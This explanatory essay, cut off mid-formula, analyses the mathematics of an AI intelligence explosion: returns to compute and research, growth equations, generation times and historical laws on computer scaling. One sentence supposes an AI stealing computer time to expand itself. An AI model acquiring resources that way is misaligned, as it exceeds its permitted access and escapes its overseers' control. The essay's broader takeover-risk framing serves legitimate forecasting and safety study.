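# Does performance grow faster than computing hardware, and does an intelligence explosion depend on it?

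## The claim and the chain of reasoning behind it

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. In this feedback loop, people build a system that is good at designing AI systems, that system designs a better one, and the better one does the same, perhaps faster. AI companies already use their systems for parts of this work, such as writing code and running experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of the loop, lists several reasons to fear it: AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, one system with bad goals could corrupt all its successors, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could end up far ahead.

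A common objection to fears of runaway AI has two premises. The first is that runaway AI requires superlinear returns, meaning that doubling the input must more than double the output. The second is that computing power gives diminishing returns, so each further gain in performance requires more computing power than the last. If both premises are true of the same returns, the feedback loop should slow down.

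The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that decades of exponential growth in processing speed and memory have brought at best linear growth in performance on tasks that call for intelligence. Edward Felten makes the same point about computer chess on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. The best chips held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by "intelligence". The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a related argument from the theory of computation, saying that it ignores extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

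### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the loop its classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The thought was already some years old. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the mechanism in a text that Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Turing's expectation, from 1951, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. The 1965 version goes as follows:

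1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

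An ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, but the argument also needs it to be able to design a machine better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies this step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. It can design a machine better than the best of those, and so better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

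The dispute is over the word "unquestionably". The steps before it lead to a series of machines, each better than the last, but such a series need not explode. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever as much as 22% better than the first. If the improvement stayed at 10% per generation, the fiftieth successor would be more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives biological evolution as a real example of a feedback loop that did not run away. Fitter species have larger populations and so more chances of a useful mutation, and mutation rates and mate selection themselves evolve.

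The gains would not fade under what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to this thesis. *Why AI may not foom* takes up this point, arguing that an AI improving itself would tend to make the easy and fruitful changes first, and later changes would bring less for the same effort.

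Good also made an assumption about returns in passing. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. This guess implies strongly superlinear returns to money, at least around the human level, but Good gave no figures for it.

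### Linear, sublinear and superlinear returns

Returns are linear when doubling the input doubles the output, sublinear when the output less than doubles, and superlinear when it more than doubles. Elasticity is the percentage change in output when the input rises by one percent. Returns are superlinear when elasticity is above 1 and sublinear when it is below 1.

In a power law, the output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed power, and that power is the elasticity. In logarithmic growth, each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output, so the elasticity falls as the input grows. The table shows what happens to an output that starts at 1.

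| Relationship | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 4 | Input 8 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear power law (input squared) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Sublinear power law (square root of input) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic (each doubling adds 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | falls from 0.7 to 0.3 |

People use "diminishing returns" to describe both of the last two rows, which are similar up to an input of 8 but diverge later. At an input of 1,024, the square root is 32 and the logarithmic output is only 6.

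All of these terms relate an output to an input, which is easy to confuse with growth over time. If computing power doubles every two years and performance follows its square root, performance still grows exponentially, doubling every four years. If performance follows the logarithm of computing power, it grows linearly, gaining a fixed amount every two years. Thorstad describes this second pattern, in which hardware grows exponentially and performance linearly. It implies logarithmic returns, which is a stronger claim than sublinearity. Thorstad also infers that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would require capacity to grow faster than exponentially. This is true for logarithmic returns but not for a sublinear power law, as the square-root case shows.

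### Three links in the loop

Between a new stock of chips and faster progress in AI there are three links, which discussions of the subject often run together.

- Hardware to calculations per second. More or better processors can do more calculations, but how many more depends on how well the work divides among them.
- Calculations to performance on tasks. This covers how much better a system plays chess, forecasts the weather or writes software when it has more calculations to spend. Thorstad's evidence is mostly about this link.
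- Performance to the speed of further improvement. A system that does better on tasks may do better at AI research, and the question is by how much this speeds up the arrival of its successor. The proportionality thesis belongs here.

"Superlinear" can describe a single link or the whole loop, and these are different claims. If every link follows a power law, the loop's overall elasticity is the product of the elasticities of its links. In an invented example, these might be 0.9 from hardware to calculations, 0.5 from calculations to performance, and 3 from performance to the speed of improvement. One percent more hardware would then speed up improvement by about 1.35%, although two of the three links are sublinear. If the last elasticity were 2 instead of 3, the overall elasticity would be 0.9, which is sublinear.

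The premise that runaway growth needs superlinear returns is normally about the whole feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example, describes returns as increasing when doubling an AI's capability more than doubles the rate at which it improves. The premise that computing power has diminishing returns is normally about the relationship between calculations and performance. Drawing a conclusion from the two premises also requires knowing something about how performance contributes to research.

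Another difficulty is that performance has no natural unit. A test score of 60% cannot double, however much the system improves. Changing the scale can turn a sublinear relationship into a superlinear one, and it changes the elasticity of both links that involve performance. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. Many recent models avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently an AI uses its hardware, which is easier to measure. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

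Compute, the amount of calculation available or used, also has several uses. Training compute builds a model, and more of it can make the model more capable. Inference compute runs the model, and more of it can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. Experimental compute tests research ideas, and more of it lets human or artificial researchers try out more of them. Each use has its own returns, so high or low returns to one are weak evidence about the others.

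What a computer system achieves depends on its software as well as its hardware. Software efficiency is how much a system achieves per unit of compute, and it improves with better algorithms, data and code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of image-recognition systems by the AI company OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to train one to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so for that one task, a machine with hardware unchanged since 2012 had 44 times its original effective compute by 2019.

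### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Much of the early debate was about whether an intelligence explosion is possible in principle. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated it as a question of quantity and identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, or a population of AIs, can use its cognitive work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more cognitive work, which it can reinvest in the same way. The returns are how much more cognitive work each round yields.

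Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had had the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop's generation time, the time one turn takes, therefore matters as much as the return on each turn.

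Yudkowsky then sketches three positions on AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", which is the objection from diminishing returns, k is below 1. On this view, most problems need exponentially more computing for a linear gain, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is 1,000 units, the first round returns 6.908 (using natural logarithms), the second returns 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.

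In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and no single system would matter much compared with everyone else. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is far above 1. The argument for this is that later gains in intelligence during human evolution did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

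If k is above 1, growth can be exponential even when returns are only linear. In a reactor with a fixed k, twice as many neutrons produce twice as many in the next generation, which is a linear relationship. The number of neutrons still grows exponentially when k is above 1, because each generation is larger than the last. Yudkowsky describes world economic output the same way, as roughly linear returns with a multiplier above 1. Superlinear returns would mean that k itself rises as the quantity grows.

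Yudkowsky was wary of settling the question by picking a favourite precedent. The report lists about a dozen records, from computer chess to Intel's research spending, and their curves are quite different. He advised treating these as facts about different kinds of investment, all of them true, and looking for their causes.

### A loop through chips and a loop through software

Better AI can help produce its successor in two main ways. One is through chips, where AI systems design faster processors, factories make them, and the next AI systems run on them. Chalmers calls the extreme version a "speed explosion". Suppose processor speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are AIs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, so an infinite series of doublings fits into four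 years. Chalmers adds that physical limits would cut the series short. The designers only need to become faster, not cleverer, but the calculation holds only if factories keep pace with them.

Forethought, a research organisation, defines a software intelligence explosion as one driven by a feedback loop in software alone, with the stock of hardware held fixed. "Software" here includes the model's structure, training algorithm and training data, the methods of prompting and fine-tuning it, and the "scaffolding" that connects it to tools or other models. Real cases could combine improvements in software and hardware. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI rewrites its own code, but it may also buy or steal time on existing computers, which gives it more hardware without waiting for a factory to make new chips.

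The objection from diminishing returns applies differently to the two loops. A loop through chips depends on all three links, starting with the one from hardware to calculations. In a software loop, the hardware stays fixed and growth comes from software efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the labour on the same machines. The relevant returns are then the returns to research, meaning how much the additional labour can further improve efficiency. Fixed hardware still matters because it limits how many experiments can run at once, and because training each new generation of systems could take months.

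## What the growth equations require

Whether progress in the feedback loop speeds up, holds steady or slows down depends on how much faster the AI improves as its level rises. Most models of the loop express this in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace and is unrelated to the k of Yudkowsky's reactor. The loop exponent p is the elasticity of the whole loop, so when A is 1% higher, it rises about p% faster.

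### Exponents below, at and above 1

At p = 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to the level already reached. This gives exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other exponent, dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives:

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

When p is below 1, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−p)). Growth is linear at p = 0, proportional to the square of time at p = 0.5, and proportional to the tenth power at p = 0.9. This growth can be fast for a long time, but its percentage rate keeps falling, so exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes it.

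When p is above 1, the last term is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero at a definite date. The left-hand side is now a negative power of A, which can be zero only if A is infinite. Growth is therefore singular, meaning that A passes every finite level before that date.

The percentage growth rate of A is kA^(p−1), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1). At p = 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 5.3 years in total. At p = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so A stays finite at every date.

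An exponent only slightly above 1 still leads to infinity, but much later. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated when in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), whose title refers to Vernor Vinge, who made the word "singularity" popular. If A₀ and k are both 1, A reaches infinity at time 1/(p−1), where p is the exponent. That time is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and 100 for an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of 1.01, the curve would be hard to tell apart from a plain exponential for a long time. After 10 units of time, A has reached about 38,000, against 22,000 for the plain exponential.

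World population once grew faster than exponentially. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). More people could farm more land, and they also invented better ways of farming. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any such acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve.

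In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite by the date in the equation. A model that goes to infinity can still be useful, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of room. The model may fit for only a short time but cover a very large range of capabilities.

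### The condition for reaching infinity

A power law is only one possibility. More generally, the speed of improvement is some function of the level, dA/dt = f(A). Rising by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time needed for the whole climb:

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite value, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, since otherwise A would stop growing.

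The table gives the long-run behaviour for several choices of f(A), leaving out constants. In the rows with singular growth, s is the time left before the solution becomes infinite.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | Level A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | No |
| log A | about t log t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A^0.7 | t^3.3 | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t), doubly exponential | No |
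| A(log A)² | e^(1/s) | Yes |
| A^1.3 | 1/s^3.3 | Yes |
| A² | 1/s | Yes |
| e^A | log(1/s) | Yes |

The row for A log A shows that superlinear returns don't always take A to infinity in finite time, although they do in the simple equation. A grows faster than any exponential, but the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity. Starting from a level of 2.7, where log A is 1, A reaches 10^100 after 5.4 units of time, while exponential growth with f(A) = A takes 229. With A(log A)², A reaches infinity after a single unit.

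Ord reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought A log A more plausible than A raised to any power above 1. Kurzweil believed that long-run data on technology already showed doubly exponential growth, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another's work, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Ord finds this form plausible but considers the range of such functions narrow. If ideas get harder to find at even a modest rate, growth is slower than exponential.

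### How two sublinear parts make a superlinear whole

When two effects multiply, their exponents add. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each computer's power grows in proportion to the world's knowledge, and that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If the number of computers is fixed, knowledge grows exponentially. If their number also grows in proportion to knowledge, total power is proportional to the square of knowledge, and growth is singular, meaning that knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Both effects are linear, and Moravec was surprised to find the threshold for singular growth in a range where he had expected tame growth.

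Each effect can even be sublinear, and recent models of AI research work this way. They start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. λ measures how much extra parallel effort increases research output. It is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of technology falls. Jones explained technology's steady exponential growth by exponential population growth.

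The returns to research, r, also follow from the law. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. This requires λ times the growth rate of labour, L, to equal β times the growth rate of technology. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as labour, and this ratio is r. If labour grows by 5% a year and r is 1.6, technology grows by 8% a year.

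Davidson and colleagues define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. They use cumulative input because technology builds on all the work done so far. In a year, 200 people add twice as much input as 100 people, but doubling the workforce overnight does not double the level of technology.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. A becomes software efficiency, and AI labour is compute times efficiency, L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

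dA/dt = δC^λA^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with p = 1+λ−β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. The loop can therefore accelerate even if extra research labour has diminishing returns and ideas get harder to find.

The next table works through three invented cases, in each of which the first doubling of A takes a year.

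| λ | β | p = 1+λ−β | r = λ/β | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 30 | 273 |

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling A doubles the labour, which multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^0.8, or 1.74. The higher level of technology also directly multiplies it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Both factors are below 2, but their product is 2.46, so the loop speeds up. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the factors are 1.41 and 1.15, and their product is 1.62, so the loop slows down.

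The exponent matters much less over ten doublings than over twenty. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times higher, and the accelerating loop gets there in roughly half the time of the exponential one, even though it eventually goes to infinity. If software can improve only a thousandfold before reaching a limit, the length of the first doubling may matter as much as whether p is above or below 1.

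*Why AI may not foom* states the threshold without algebra: growth speeds up if each doubling of software quality is less than twice as hard as the one before. This assumes that doubling the labour doubles the pace of work, so that λ is 1. In the third case of the table, each doubling is only 1.74 times as hard as the last, but growth still slows down because doubling the labour makes the work only 1.41 times as fast.

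Papers on the subject use r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent in the growth equation, which is p here, while Davidson and others use it for λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether growth speeds up or slows down, but wrong about how quickly, because p = 1+β(r−1). In the first case of the table, using the λ/β value of 1.6 as the exponent would make each doubling 34% shorter than the last, instead of 19%.

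Because r compares two growth rates, researchers can in principle estimate it from past data. The research organisation Epoch AI describes this as the conventional method in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, r is above 1, and automating the research should lead to an explosion, though Epoch AI cautions that limits on doing research in parallel could delay it. For software, Davidson and colleagues put r around the threshold of 1, possibly a little higher.

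Separate loops also reinforce each other. Suppose AI labour improves both software and chips, with an r of 0.6 for each. If labour grew by 1% a year, software efficiency and compute would each grow by 0.6%. Labour is the product of the two, so it would then grow by about 1.2%, and growth would speed up, whereas either loop alone would slow down. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

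All of these results depend on how far labour alone can advance research. Research also needs compute for experiments, and if a loop needs more compute than the hardware provides, its exponent will be lower than the one calculated from λ and β.

### A logarithmic score and a logarithmic research output

Researchers often measure performance on a logarithmic scale. In chess, a 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds rise exponentially, by a third every year. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description. The choice does not affect whether growth is singular.

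Let I = log A. A proportional change in A is an absolute change in I, so:

dI/dt = (dA/dt)/A = kA^(p−1) = ke^((p−1)I)

At p = 1, A grows exponentially and I grows linearly. At p = 2, with A₀ and k both 1, A is 1/(1−t) and I is −log(1−t). After 0.9 units of time, A is 10 and I is 2.3. After 0.999 units, A is 1,000 and I is 6.9. The logarithmic measure grows slowly until just before t = 1, but it also becomes infinite at that point. A quantity grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does, so switching to a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a singularity.

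This does not hold for the weaker property of growing faster than exponentially. When A grows doubly exponentially, log A grows only exponentially. A claim that AI progress is "super-exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale on which progress is measured.

Suppose a test score rises by one point with each doubling of effective compute. The score then grows logarithmically with compute, and the objection from diminishing returns is often based only on this. But the feedback loop depends on how much research a system does at each score. If each extra point doubles the speed of improvement, that speed is proportional to effective compute, and p is 1. If each point triples it, p is about 1.6, and if each point raises it by 40%, p is about 0.5. The same test results are compatible with all three values of p, and so is Thorstad's pattern, in which hardware grows exponentially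 and performance linearly.

If research output grows only with the logarithm of compute, each point in the example adds the same fixed amount to the speed of improvement. The equation is then dA/dt = log A, and growth is barely faster than linear, which is close to Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". Going from a level of 1,000 to 2,000 takes 137 units of time, and going from one million to two million takes about 70,000.

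Jones's law similarly rules out singular growth if labour contributes log L to research instead of L^λ. The percentage growth rate of A is then δ log(CA)/A^β. Any positive power of A eventually outgrows its logarithm, so for any β above zero this rate falls towards zero and growth is slower than exponential. If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and the result is essentially Kurzweil's A log A, which is faster than exponential but never infinite.

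Some changes of scale do affect whether a quantity has a singularity. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine's reliability rises to 100% at some date, this time becomes infinite on that date, although nothing impossible has happened. Similarly, an early description of black holes had an infinity at the event horizon that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. Ord thinks that time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems complete half the time, behave much like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system could still be poor at other things. Likewise, unlimited effective compute might not help much with work whose quality is hard to score automatically, since much recent training relies on tasks with answers that a program can check.

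### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. For AI, each step may take months or years.

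Ord therefore uses an equation for steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is the level after n turns of the loop. After any finite number of turns A is still finite, however steep the function f. For example, f(A) = A² now gives doubly exponential growth, whereas it gives singular growth in continuous time. A could become infinite by some date only if the AI completed infinitely many turns before then.

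This makes the length of each turn, the generation time, decisive. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

- **Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total. The name recalls the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- **Boundlessness condition:** the gains in A add up to infinity.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink, but their sum has no upper limit, and the times add up to about 101 years, so growth is singular. In practice, this second loop would achieve very little for almost the whole century, because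 the sum of 1/n needs 12,367 turns just to pass 10.

Chalmers's speed explosion meets both conditions, because each doubling of processor speed takes half as long as the one before. Ord traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose model was more detailed. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. Once an AI community of the same size joined them, the halving time would fall to two years. The AI researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more of them.

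In Solomonoff's equations, growth reaches infinity at a finite date under any steady rate of spending. If a year's spending buys AI equal to a tenth of the human community at the initial price, this takes about 11 years. With a tenth of the spending, it still takes only a little over 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. In an afterthought, he also argued that a machine n times larger would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking. This would put λ above 1 in Jones's law.

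Moravec found that processor speed does not need to double with each generation. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes a year, all the later ones together take less than eight months. If they are only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. Ord puts the threshold at about n × log n × log(log n) × …. The same series of logarithms separates singular from non-singular growth in the continuous equation.

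### Why a minimum generation time still allows very fast growth

If every turn of the loop takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many turns fit before any date, and the Zeno condition fails. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, improving the training of large models takes months, and rewriting the scaffolding around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

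A minimum generation time limits how often AI improves, but not how much it improves each time. Suppose every generation takes three months and makes the AI four times as capable on some scale. After a year it is 256 times as capable, and after two years about 65,000 times. This is exponential growth with a constant generation time. If each generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still not become infinite in a finite time.

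For the same reason, rising growth rates are not a sign of an approaching singularity. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting value within a year but never become infinite. Its doubling time would shrink towards zero, but only a shrinking generation time could produce a singularity.

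The most obvious source of delay is the need to train new models from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining slows an explosion without preventing acceleration. According to the note, if the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and usually more than seven months.

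The theoretical part of the note assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. This is reasonable for a while, since a developer whose training algorithm becomes twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time. But the developer could instead keep the run the same length and get a better model. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, and his theorem implies that growth is then no longer singular. This is compatible with Forethought's estimates, which concern how many months a large but finite amount of progress would take.

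Ord describes a plausible course of events in which human research first improves AI exponentially. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so progress becomes faster than exponential. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Finally, the technology approaches a limit and levels off. The period of acceleration would end long before any date at which the equations reach infinity, but it could still be the most disruptive part.

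Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, and it would not require superlinear returns in any part of the loop. If automation made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve stayed the same, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### How much a measured exponent can settle

Ord warns that measuring whether the loop's elasticity is above 1 over some period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, unless the form of f(A) is already known. Whether growth blows up depends on how f(A) behaves as A increases without limit, and a measurement covers only a small part of the function.

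Suppose f(A) equals A² up to a level of 1,000 and then stays constant. Every measurement below 1,000 gives an elasticity of 2, but growth is linear after that. If f(A) instead equals the square root of A up to 1,000 and A² above that, early measurements give an elasticity of 0.5, even though the process ends in an explosion. The slow stretch may take a long time, but a finite delay does not affect whether the integral converges.

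Limits on software efficiency are one simple reason f(A) might change. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* points out that for any given task and hardware, some program is the most efficient possible. A program already 25% as efficient as the best can double its efficiency only twice more. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a method, and of the available training data. In the equation with a fixed exponent, returns diminish at the same rate forever, so progress may slow but never stops. If there is a ceiling, f(A) falls to zero at some level.

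Noise is another problem close to the threshold. Over five doublings, doubling times become 19% longer with an exponent of 0.95 and 16% shorter with an exponent of 1.05. Available measures of AI capability are much too rough to show this difference reliably, even though growth is slower than exponential in the first case and reaches a singularity in finite time in the second.

Ord still considers an elasticity above 1 some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 some evidence against it. He would also want to know how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. AI companies have the data on generation times, and he suggests requiring the leading ones to report how long a generation takes, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

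## Does adding processors give more than proportional speed?

The first link in the feedback loop runs from hardware to calculations per second. In the early decades of computing, many people believed this link was strongly superlinear, because a computer that cost twice as much seemed about four times as fast.

### Grosch's law

Herb Grosch proposed in a 1953 paper on digital computers as research tools that a machine has to be a hundred times as fast to cut the cost of each calculation to a tenth. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the passage, in which a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a large machine could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Under Grosch's rule, a machine a hundred times as fast costs only ten times as much per hour. Speed is therefore proportional to the square of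 cost, an elasticity of 2, and this relation is known as Grosch's law. Good guessed in 1965 that a machine costing twice as much as a human-level one would be ultraintelligent, and Grosch's law implied that it would be four times as fast.

Kenneth Knight of Stanford tested Grosch's law in the 1960s on 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. Knight estimated each machine's speed from about 30 characteristics and compared it with the rental price. For 1950 to 1961, the exponent on cost was 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work, both close to Grosch's 2. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) repeated the calculation with modern statistical methods and got 2.38 for commercial work and 3.56 for scientific work. The scientific figure is so far from Knight's that one of the two analyses probably contains a large mistake.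 For the later machines, both analyses give exponents between 2.5 and 3.1, so the returns were even higher than the square rule predicted.

These figures relate speed to what customers paid. Sellers may have set rents partly by how much customers were willing to pay, and Shape of Code finds no reliable data on what the machines cost to design and build. The high exponents are therefore weak evidence that the hardware itself had superlinear returns.

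Later studies disagreed about how far Grosch's law still held. *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* (1979) dismissed single measures like Grosch's as "so oversimplified as to be meaningless". Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size but not between small machines and large ones. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* added that it no longer applied to minicomputers. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) concluded that returns to scale were constant, which would make performance proportional to price. A letter in reply, *Grosch's Law*, objected that Mendelson had assumed constant returns at the start.

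Grosch defended his law in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, arguing that a $5,000 desktop computer may calculate very cheaply, but it needs disks, printers and software before it can do much real work, and the full system costs far more. This argument became moot when cheap microprocessors drove mainframes and minicomputers out of the market, which Shape of Code dates to the early 1990s. According to *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007), systems that combine many microprocessors had been replacing the older types since the mid-1980s. Buying more computing power now usually means buying more processors, and the returns depend on how well they can share a job.

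### Amdahl's limit and Gustafson's reply

While Grosch's law was still in force, Gene Amdahl of IBM compared putting extra hardware into a single machine with using it to add a second processor. Amdahl (1967), *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, accepted that twice the hardware in a single machine could give four times the performance, if designers knew how to use it. Two processors side by side, by contrast, needed 2.2 times the hardware, because the connections to their shared memory took up the extra 0.2, and gave only 1.8 times the performance, because they sometimes had to wait for each other.

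Amdahl's main objection was that some work has to happen in sequence. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs managed data, which could not be done in parallel, and this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose system might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even with such a reduction, unlimited processors would make the whole job only five to seven times as fast.

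The formula known as Amdahl's law expresses this argument. If s is the share of a single processor's running time that goes on serial work, and N is the number of processors, then:

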